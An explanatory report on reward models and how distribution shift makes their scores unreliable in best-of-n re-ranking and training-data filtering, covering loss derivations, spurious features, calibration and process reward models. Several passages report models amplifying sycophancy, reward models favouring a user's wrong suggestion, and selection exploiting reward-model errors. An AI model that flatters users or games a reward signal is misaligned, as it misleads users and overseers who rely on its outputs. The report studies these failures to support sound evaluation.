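# Reward-model distribution shift in data filtering and best-of-n re-ranking

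## What reward models are and how they are used to select responses

A reward model is a machine-learning model, usually built from a language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers of large language models train reward models because human judgement is slow and costly to collect, while a reward model can score millions of responses using only computing time. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes three uses: selecting data for fine-tuning a language model, giving feedback during reinforcement learning, and ranking several candidate answers to a user's question.

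In both data filtering and best-of-n re-ranking, a language model generates more responses than needed, and developers use a reward model's scores to choose which ones to keep. Problems arise because the reward model was trained on responses from one source, but developers then use it to score responses from another or to select a few extreme ones.

Some tasks need no reward model because a program can run code against tests or compare a mathematical answer with the known one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checkers only work when the tests or the answer are available. Many of them also judge only the end result. Reward models can be used for questions that have no reference answer, and they can also grade the intermediate steps.

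### Policies, prompts and preference pairs

A prompt is the text a user or developer gives a language model, and a response (many papers write "completion") is the text the model returns. The language model that generates the responses is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model samples its responses according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different responses to select from.

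Most reward models learn from preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt, and a judge has marked one as better ("chosen") and the other as worse ("rejected"). The judge may be a person or another language model. In an early example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers collected the original human-written summaries of Reddit posts, along with summaries from the current policy, the initial policy and various baselines. People then compared two summaries of the same post and picked the better one.

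*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI scaled this up for its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so ranking nine responses gives 36 pairs for little more effort than reading them. The reward model's dataset covered 33,000 prompts. Most of the responses came from policies fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations, and some came from later policies trained with reinforcement learning. The dataset therefore provides direct evidence only about responses that a few policies wrote at the time.

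### The Bradley-Terry loss

To turn pairs into scores, developers use a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the training loss from it. Each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i / (p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r_i}$, where the score $r_i$ can be any number, gives

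$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, evaluated at $z = r_i - r_j$. It turns any difference in scores into a probability.

Training adjusts the reward model $r_\theta$ so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For one preference pair, with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

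$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the model assigns the human's choice a probability of 69%. The loss is $-\log 0.69$, or about 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 31% and the loss 1.17. If the chosen response scored 3 points higher than the rejected one, the loss would be only 0.05, and training on the pair would change the model little.

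The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss, which is why OpenAI could shift its reward model's scores so that human demonstrations averaged zero. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the loss would also stay the same if the model added a different constant to the scores for each prompt. A response that scores 2 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another.

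Reasoning tasks often use other kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model is trained on individual solutions labeled correct or incorrect. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, and developers combine the step scores into one, for example by taking their product or minimum. Selection then works the same way.

### The learned score and the true reward

The true reward is the quality that somebody actually wants: that the proof is correct, say, or that the people using the system would prefer this answer. The reward model's score only approximates it. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, write the true reward as $r^*(x,y)$ and the learned score as $\hat r(x,y)$, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and define the error at each prompt and response as

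$$e(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y).$$

A positive error means that the reward model overrates the response. This error is usually impossible to compute in practice, because preference labels show only which of two responses a judge preferred, not the value of $r^*$ for either one.

The labels are noisy too. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models that OpenAI trained on labels from four-fifths of these contractors predicted the same contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy, and the remaining fifth's choices with 69.6%. Some of the gap between score and true reward is therefore human disagreement, which training would not remove.

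Taste does not explain all of this, though. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on prompts where, in most cases, one of four responses is right, so guessing scores 25%. The best reward model in the paper's table, an open model called Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. On prompts with an exact constraint, such as answering without the letter u, it scored 66.3%, which means that it ranked a response that broke the constraint first on about a third of those prompts.

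### Best-of-n re-ranking

The simpler of the two selection procedures runs while a user waits for an answer:

1. Sample $n$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to the prompt from the policy.
2. Score each one with the reward model, giving $r_1, \dots, r_n$.
3. Return the response with the highest score and discard the rest.

Malik and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ re-ranking by sampling 16 responses per prompt from one 8-billion-parameter model and selecting the response that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The prompts came from tests that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. Reward models that did well on *RewardBench 2* also tended to select better answers, with a correlation of 0.87. This is decent evidence that accuracy on a fixed test predicts re-ranking performance, at least for 16 candidates from a fairly ordinary model.

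Majority voting samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer, so it fails when the policy is usually wrong. Re-ranking can still work in that case because a good reward model can identify one correct solution among fifteen bad ones, as Liu and colleagues observe. However, re-ranking cannot select a solution that the policy never produced, so it also depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the policy gives to good responses.

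### Filtering

Filtering uses the same scores to build training data. When the responses come from the policy that is about to learn from them, the usual name is rejection sampling, or rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, calls it one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field, and breaks it down roughly as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts, often the ones from an earlier round of fine-tuning.
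2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Score every response with the reward model.
4. Keep the responses that score well.
5. Fine-tune the policy on what remains, so that it becomes more likely to write text of that kind.

The fourth step hides a choice. Lambert illustrates it with five prompts and four responses to each, scored like this:

| Prompt | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
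|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Keeping the top response per prompt selects responses with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so every prompt stays in the data. If we instead keep the five highest scores overall, prompt 3 contributes two responses and prompt 5 none. A threshold of 0.7 would have the same effect here. The advantage of using an overall ranking or a threshold is that it can drop a prompt on which every response was poor. But both methods compare scores across prompts, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not make those scores comparable, so they may also drop a prompt merely because the reward model gives every response to it a low score.

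When filtering training data, developers also score responses from sources other than the policy, such as a stronger model or an existing dataset, and train on the highest-scoring ones.

For a single prompt, filtering that keeps only the top-scoring response selects the same text as best-of-n re-ranking. Re-ranking doesn't change the policy, so if the reward model overrates a response, one user gets one bad answer and the error doesn't affect later answers. Filtering adds the overrated response to the training data, which makes the next model somewhat more likely to write like it, including on prompts that no reward model ever scored. Re-ranking also needs compute for $n$ responses to every question, while filtering needs it only once, before training.

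In an experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers scored candidate responses with the same Skywork model that led *RewardBench 2*, then fine-tuned on the highest-scoring one. This tended to suppress some brittle kinds of misbehaviour but systematically amplified sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The paper recommends auditing this kind of selection as something that changes a model's alignment, rather than treating it as a neutral way to raise capability.

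### Distribution shift

A reward model can be reused outside the project that trained it. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after its initial pretraining, uses an existing Skywork reward model instead of collecting new human labels. The developers used it to score the chosen and rejected responses in several existing datasets, and then to supply the reward for training their own policy on 75,815 prompts from one of those datasets. This approach is cheap and easy to reproduce, but it also means that the reward model scores text from policies whose outputs may not have been in its training data.

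Distribution shift occurs when a model runs on data from a different probability distribution than its training data. A reward model's data are pairs of a prompt and a response, so either part can shift. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested the two shifts separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses each reduced accuracy, and the reward model was more sensitive to the shift in responses.

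Responses can become unfamiliar to a reward model in two ways, labeled here with terms coined for this report: generator shift and selection shift.

Generator shift occurs when a reward model scores responses from a different policy than the one that produced its training responses. For example, a developer might train a reward model on responses from last year's language model and then use it to score responses from this year's model, which may make different mistakes.

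Selection shift can arise even when the responses come from the same policy that generated the reward model's training data. Suppose a manager receives two hundred job applications and interviews only the applicant with the most impressive CV. That CV came from the same pool as the others but is not typical of it. The applicant may be outstanding or may have exaggerated, and exaggeration is more common among the most impressive CVs than among average ones. The same is true of the response chosen by best-of-n, which becomes less typical as $n$ grows.

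Existing terms divide these cases slightly differently. Tang and colleagues use "reward shift" for the case where a reward model trained on earlier or mixed policies scores the current policy's responses, and they separate prompt mismatch from policy mismatch. Generator shift is close to their policy mismatch. Lambert uses the related term "off-policy" for data from any language model other than the one being trained.

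Tang and colleagues also show how much a shift can matter. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's typical error (the root mean square of $e$) on its training distribution $D_{\text{train}}$. On a new distribution $D_{\text{new}}$, the average score can then differ from the average true reward by at most $C\varepsilon$, where

$$C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{D_{\text{new}}}{D_{\text{train}}}\right)^{2}\right]}.$$

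The proof is for reinforcement learning, but the inequality holds for any two distributions with a finite $C$. With no shift, $C$ is 1. Suppose a filter keeps one in four responses from the same policy and prompts that supplied the training data. The kept responses are then four times as common as before and the others are gone, so $C = \sqrt{16 \times \tfrac14} = 2$. With a typical error of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, the average score of the kept responses could be wrong by up to 0.2.

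This is an upper bound, and the actual error may be far smaller. Under selection shift alone, the share of responses that survive limits $C$. Under generator shift, $C$ is infinite if the new policy writes responses that had no chance of appearing in the training data, and a small training error then guarantees nothing about the scores.

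## Why scores become unreliable on unfamiliar responses

Training on preference pairs directly constrains only the scores of the responses in those pairs. The score of any other response depends on how the neural network happens to generalise.

### Many scoring functions fit the same preferences

If linking every pair of responses that a judge compared joins all the responses into one network, the preference probabilities determine every Bradley-Terry score up to a shared constant, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains. In preference data for language models, however, judges compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt forms a separate cluster, and a new response from a policy isn't linked to any other response.

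A toy reward model shows what can go wrong. Suppose it computes

$$r = a \cdot \text{correct} + b \cdot \text{length},$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and length is in hundreds of words. In every training pair, the chosen response is correct and 100 words longer than the rejected one, which is wrong. The difference in scores is then $a + b$, so the loss depends only on that sum. Now take a new pair, in which the wrong response is 200 words longer than the correct one. The difference is $a - 2b$, and three models that fit the training data equally well disagree completely:

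| $a$ | $b$ | Probability given to the better response, training pairs | Probability given to the better response, new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 18% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 0.2% |

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same preference data, however large the sample, and that a feature that merely accompanies quality can look the same as one that matters. For example, if the correct response in every training pair is also the longer one, a million more such pairs would not distinguish a model that rewards correctness from one that rewards length, but a few pairs in which a short correct response beat a long wrong one would.

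This problem is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) uses the term for training procedures that produce models with equal accuracy on familiar data but different behaviour under distribution shift. Even changing the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines a network's starting weights and the order or choice of its training data, can cause these differences.

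Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this on reward models in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, using different random seeds at both stages. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out summary comparisons, the largest models (3 billion parameters) averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, so they would have looked interchangeable on an ordinary test.

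When the reward models were used to pick the best of 16 summaries from a policy, two models with different pretraining seeds picked the same summary 40% of the time. Two models with the same pretraining seed but different fine-tuning seeds agreed 57% of the time. Chance agreement would be about 6%, so the models agreed far more than chance but still often picked different summaries.

Disagreement about the top pick doesn't prove that either pick was bad, since several of the 16 summaries may have been about equally good. A second experiment provides better evidence for an effect of distribution shift. Eisenstein and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning and repeatedly used the reward models to rank its latest summaries. The rankings agreed less and less as training went on, particularly when the training only weakly limited how far the policy moved from its starting point.

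Raw scores can exaggerate disagreement between reward models. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), researchers used the same data to train ten scoring layers on top of the same frozen language model. The variance of the ten scores for a single response averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets, or a standard deviation of roughly 2. But some of this variance may come from the arbitrary constant that each model can add to the scores of all responses to a prompt, which doesn't affect their ranking. Eisenstein and colleagues discouraged such offsets with a small penalty on the sum of the two scores in each pair of responses.

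The base model, the language model from which a reward model is trained, also affects scores where the preference data provide little information. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, two families of open models, with identical data and settings. They scored every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and independence relatively high, while Gemma-based models favored words about relationships. Training on about 77,000 preference pairs narrowed the gap early on but didn't close it. Mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and a gap remained even then with a third base model, Qwen. One-word answers are unlike the whole responses that reward models are meant to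 score, but these results show that preference training doesn't erase what a model learned earlier.

This problem may also affect today's best reward models, which were trained on far more data than the T5 models. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected responses to 1,000 rewritten prompts from a pool of 20 language models. They then found the ten responses pairs on which each pair of ten reward models disagreed most, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 which response was better. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model that led *RewardBench 2*, agreed with the judge on only 24.9% of its pairs, while an older and larger Skywork model agreed on 91.6%.

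The 24.9% means that the judge sided against the *RewardBench 2* leader in about three-quarters of its biggest disagreements with other reward models. It doesn't measure accuracy on typical responses. The ten models averaged about 50% because when two models rank a pair in opposite orders, one of them must disagree with the judge. The result depends on a single AI judge and on rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, which a few extreme scores could distort. Still, it's a good reason not to assume that the leader on a fixed test will also be the most reliable on new responses.

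### Spurious features

In the toy model, length was a spurious feature because it correlated with quality in the training data but did not cause it. Under Lamparth and colleagues' more precise definition, a feature is spurious on a given distribution if the expected true reward does not depend on it once we know the prompt and the response's other features. The definition specifies a distribution because the relationship between a feature and reward can change. For example, longer answers may well be better on average when careful people write them, but not when a language model pads them.

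In the mathematics questions of the original RewardBench test, every correct solution happened to put the final answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect solution put it under the heading "# Answer". *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two formats and left the mathematics unchanged. Accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. That is still well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the reward model was not relying on format alone, but format explained a good part of its original score.

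The swap was one of 28 changes that Wu and colleagues made to the test, none of which should have altered which response was better. Some were artificial, such as adding the comment "# bad" after every line of code. Others imitated typing errors or reworded the text. All ten of the leading reward models they tested became less accurate, sometimes falling below chance, and the conventional reward model that was best on the original test no longer ranked first after 18 of the 28 changes. Ordinary rewording reduced accuracy less than most of the stranger changes. For a reward model that the researchers trained themselves, paraphrasing lowered accuracy on chat questions by 5 points, while the other changes lowered it by about 16 on average.

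Wu and colleagues' result fits well with the seed experiment, in which Eisenstein and colleagues changed the reward model but kept the responses the same. Wu and colleagues instead kept the same reward model and changed the responses in ways that shouldn't matter. Rankings changed in both cases, although accuracy on the original held-out data had given little indication that they would.

Length is the best-known spurious feature, and it shows how hard such features are to fix. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems, both under 200 words on average. They then had a language model lengthen the correct answers to almost 500 words. The oldest reward model, a 2023 model built on Microsoft's DeBERTa, did no better than chance on the original pairs but usually scored the correct answer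 higher once it was longer. Several newer models gave the lengthened answer a lower score, sometimes below that of a short incorrect one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models rely on style. A language model rewrites each response in plainer styles, giving a short version, a detailed version in plain text and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. In the easy comparisons, the better response is also longer or more heavily formatted. The hard comparisons reverse this, so a reward model that relies on style does well on the easy ones and badly on the hard ones.

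A feature can also affect a reward model's scores even if it didn't predict preferences in the training data. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were in list format. Yet after they trained policies against five reward models, three of the policies wrote lists about half the time. A developer who checked the training data for suspicious correlations would probably not have looked at lists.

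Removing one spurious feature does not necessarily solve the problem either. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model using a Skywork reward model with a penalty for length. The responses got shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither of these side effects appeared without the penalty. They prove that no score on a fixed test distribution can show whether a bias is gone or has moved to another feature, even if the testers know the true reward of every response. Testers need to look at the responses that the altered reward model leads to, such as those it selects under best-of-n.

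### Accuracy and calibration under shift

LeVine and colleagues tested unfamiliar prompts and responses on the DeBERTa reward model that Fein and colleagues later examined. LeVine's team evaluated the model on OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, which resemble its training data. To create a shift, they translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

They recorded calibration as well as accuracy. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right: among 100 comparisons to which it assigns 80% confidence, it should get 80 right. Confidence here means the probability that the reward model gives to whichever response it scores higher, so it is never below 50%. A common summary, which *RewardUQ* (2026) also uses for reward models, is the expected calibration error. It sorts $N$ comparisons into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the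 gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{confidence}(B_m) - \text{accuracy}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of comparisons in bin $m$. If half the comparisons have 70% confidence and 65% accuracy, and the other half have 90% confidence and 75% accuracy, the error is half of 5 plus half of 15, or 10 points. LeVine and colleagues used ten bins and averaged the results over the three languages:

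| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so translating the responses removed about 30% of the reward model's advantage over guessing, while translating the prompt removed about 9%. Accuracy on translated responses to English prompts was similar across the three languages, between 65.2% and 66.4%.

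The calibration figures are more worrying. If the reward model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 87% on English summaries and 86% on translated ones. Its accuracy was noticeably lower on the translated summaries, but its confidence would have barely changed, so a developer who saw only its scores would have had little sign of trouble.

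Translation produces only one size of shift, so LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random with varying probability. With slight damage to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence and calibration got worse. With heavier damage, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on the original summaries. However, a model can be perfectly calibrated and still useless for selection, for example if it gives every pair 50% and is right half the time. The translated summaries behaved like summaries with about 15% of their words changed, a mild shift at which calibration was poor. Responses from a slightly newer language model are probably also a mild shift, though the study didn't test that.

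I would rely on the study's general pattern, that accuracy can fall well before confidence does, more than on its exact percentages. The study covers one reward model and one dataset, and Fein and colleagues' results on length show that newer reward models can err in the opposite direction from this one. Machine translation may also have damaged some summaries more than others, so the human label may no longer have marked the better one. LeVine and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with heavily scrambled text, and say that random word changes don't represent any real-world shift.

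### Unfamiliar, misjudged and overrated responses

A reward model can score an unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, response accurately. When it makes an error, the score can be too low or too high. It can also overrate familiar responses.

A reward model can judge unfamiliar responses correctly, so unfamiliarity is a reason to check a score but doesn't prove it wrong. When LeVine and colleagues gave their reward model French summaries of English posts, it still ranked 65.5% of pairs the way the human judges had. Some of these matches were lucky guesses, but 65.5% is too far above 50% for all of them to be luck.

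Fein and colleagues put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers. Most collections of chat responses are likely to include ordinary English like this, yet the five reward models' accuracy at picking the correct answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. A small penalty for hedging might be reasonable, but a hedged correct answer should not score below a confident wrong one.

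Fein and colleagues also added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions on which a reward model had given the correct answer the highest score. The reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. Agreeing with a user is ordinary behaviour for an assistant, so a filter that removed only strange-looking responses would probably let these through.

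A model's uncertainty is not a reliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of an image classifier trained only on cats and dogs. It may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them, because its training gave it no reason to learn what sets aeroplanes apart, and it may be unsure about a familiar but ambiguous picture. A reward model trained only to separate better responses from worse ones may similarly be confident about unfamiliar responses and unsure about familiar ones.

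*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports a case in which uncertainty rose as responses became more familiar. Across a series of trained policies, the responses came closer to the reward model's training data, but several reward models disagreed about them more. The measure of closeness was fairly crude, because it compared the network's internal representation of each response with the average for the training examples, and a response can be near that average without resembling any actual example.

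Overrated responses do the most harm to selection. Suppose a policy produces four responses with true rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, and the reward model scores all but one correctly. If it underrates the best response by 0.75, re-ranking returns the second best, and the user loses only 0.1 in true reward. If it instead overrates the worst response by 0.75, that response scores 0.95, so re-ranking returns it and the user loses 0.7.

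Underrating a response can do as much harm as overrating one when there is no good runner-up, for instance when only one response is correct or every correct response contains the hedging that the reward model penalises. In most other cases, it matters a great deal whether the scores are too high or too low, and some evidence suggests that these errors don't balance out. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) compared process reward models' estimates with the actual chance that a partly finished solution would end in a correct answer. Before recalibration, the estimates were mostly too high, and they tended to be more inflated when a weaker model was writing the solution.

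## Scoring responses from a different model

Developers who download a reward model usually apply it to a policy that its makers never sampled from. Even if the prompts resemble those in the reward model's training data, the responses may not, because language models differ in how they lay out an answer, how long their steps are and what mistakes they make.

### How responses differ between models

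A process reward model (PRM) trained on one model's reasoning steps may misjudge another's. In *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) call this problem "step OOD" (out-of-distribution) and use "question OOD" for unfamiliar problems. They compared how three language models approached one puzzle, which lists the sums of pairs of five numbers and asks for the largest number. GPT-4o analysed the sums and calculated, Qwen-72B set up equations, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5B tried out possibilities in a short chain of steps and got the answer wrong. This single example illustrates the difference in style but can't show how much it harms the PRM's scoring.

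Models also differ in how easy their mistakes are to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) prompted 14 open models and GPT-4o to solve problems and then judge whether each other's solutions were correct. Strong models mostly fail on hard problems, which could distort the comparison, so they measured error detection only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other surface-level errors, while strong models might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the wrong solution read well.

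This would make a large difference to a filter. Suppose two policies each get half their solutions right, and the filter keeps 90% of the correct solutions from both. If it rejects 68% of the first policy's wrong solutions, then 74% of what it keeps from that policy is correct. If it rejects only 17% of the second policy's wrong solutions, then 52% of what it keeps is correct, compared with 50% without a filter.

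The judges in this experiment were general language models following a prompt, and none had been trained on a particular model's graded solutions. Their difficulty with strong models therefore isn't distribution shift in the strict sense. A reward model may score a stronger policy's responses inaccurately because the responses are unfamiliar or because their mistakes are harder to detect, and most experiments can't separate these causes.

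Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) found in *EST-PRM* that changing a solution's structure can change how a PRM's scores relate to correctness, even when the final answer stays the same. They distinguish inflated scores from scores that have become less sensitive to correctness. If a new policy's style raises all of its scores by 0.2, re-ranking still returns the same response, but a filter with a fixed threshold lets more bad responses through. If the scores no longer track correctness, re-ranking fails as well.

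### Search with another model's reward model

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a suspected case of generator shift. Snell and colleagues wanted to improve the mathematics of PaLM 2, a Google language model, and first trained a PRM on PRM800K, a public dataset of GPT-4 solutions whose steps people had graded. Even plain best-of-n could easily exploit this PRM by picking wrong solutions that it scored highly. Snell and colleagues thought the likely reason was that GPT-4's solutions differed from PaLM 2's, so they trained a new PRM on PaLM 2's solutions. They didn't test this explanation separately, and the new PRM also differed in being trained on automatic labels instead of human ones.

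Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, provide a broader comparison. They tested seven public PRMs, whose training solutions came from different models:

| Reward model | Base model | Source of training solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on mathematics |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on mathematics |
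| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B and 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | Llama-2, fine-tuned on mathematics, and Qwen2-Math |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 72B | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math |

The policies came from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The main comparison of PRMs used two of these policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the harder AIME 2024.

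Liu and colleagues used the PRMs for best-of-n and for search, where the PRM guides the solution while the policy is still writing it. In beam search, for example, the policy writes several possible first steps, the PRM scores them, and only the best few continue. The policy then writes several possible next steps for each of these, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete.

On MATH-500, search with the Qwen PRMs and Skywork-PRM-7B improved steadily for both policies as the budget grew. Results with Math-Shepherd and the two RLHFlow models stayed poor, and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they were worse than majority voting, which needs no reward model. A single answer from Llama was right on 49.8% of the problems, majority voting reached 66.4%, and the best strategy found reached 80.6%.

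With the weaker PRMs, best-of-n usually did better than search. In best-of-n, a PRM's errors affect only the choice among finished solutions. In search, one low score can also eliminate a correct beginning, and every later step then builds on a worse one.

Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs generalise poorly to other policies. The failures fit that explanation, but none of the seven PRMs had trained on solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and some still worked well with it. The successful ones had a base model that specialised in mathematics, and Qwen's developers had also used a language model to remove wrong steps that the automatic labels had marked as correct. Liu and colleagues note that a PRM built from a Qwen mathematics model and trained on PRM800K generalises better than PRMs built from Mistral or Llama. So the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K, which worked badly for PaLM 2, can produce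 a decent PRM, and generator shift is probably only part of the reason others failed.

Label cleaning may also explain a smaller difference between the two successful families. In one test on MATH-500, Liu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a final answer after search. With Skywork-PRM-7B, taking the highest-scoring solution gave 83.0% to 85.8% accuracy, depending on how they combined the step scores, while a majority vote among the candidates gave 86.8%. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, all the methods were within half a point of each other. The top Skywork scores were therefore less reliable than agreement among the candidates, even though this PRM had guided the search well.

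### Learning the length of another model's steps

The two RLHFlow models allow a cleaner comparison, because they have the same base model and differ mainly in whose solutions they learned from. Liu and colleagues measured those solutions in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes:

| Training data | Tokens per solution | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions from the Mistral model | 236.9 | 46.6 |
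| Solutions from the DeepSeek model | 333.1 | 58.4 |

With the same policy and search budget, the PRM trained on DeepSeek's solutions led to outputs nearly twice as long as those from the other PRM. Its training solutions were only 41% longer, so search seems to have amplified the difference. We would expect this if each PRM had learned to favour steps about as long as those in its training data and applied that preference at every step.

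One problem in the paper asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, guided by the Mistral-trained PRM, used 890 tokens and answered 660, which contains a 6. The PRM gave 0.87 to the step that produced this number. The same policy, guided by the DeepSeek-trained PRM, used 2,419 tokens, tried several numbers and correctly answered 2220. Both final answers scored 0.81.

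This example shows the effect a bias towards short solutions can have, but it doesn't show that the longer style is more reliable in general. The DeepSeek model was also better at mathematics, so the two models' solutions differ in more than length. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, search with either PRM did worse than majority voting.

Some errors had little to do with length. In a geometry problem, a solution treated one of the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle as the hypotenuse, and its final answer still scored 0.99. In other cases, a PRM gave low scores to correct steps or placed an error at the wrong step. Liu and colleagues saw such errors on problems from the MATH dataset, which the PRMs had been trained on, as well as on the unfamiliar AIME problems, so unfamiliar questions can't be the whole cause. Generator shift may have contributed to the errors on both datasets, because the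 solutions to the MATH problems also came from other policies.

### Learning from a weaker model

Many PRMs can also misjudge a stronger policy because of how their training labels are made. Human labels for every step are expensive, so developers often estimate a step's quality by having a language model finish the solution many times from that point. If most attempts reach the right answer, the step gets a high label. The label therefore measures how likely that model is to reach the right answer from that step.

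Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, sampled 15 solutions to each problem and then 16 completions from each step. If a share $p$ of the completions reach the correct answer, their formula gives the step the label

$$r = \frac{1}{\eta} \ln\left(1 - p + p\,e^{\eta}\right),$$

where the setting $\eta$ controls how generously the formula treats a step that only sometimes leads to the right answer. When $\eta$ is close to 0, the label is simply $p$. When $\eta$ is very large, a single successful completion is enough for a label close to 1.

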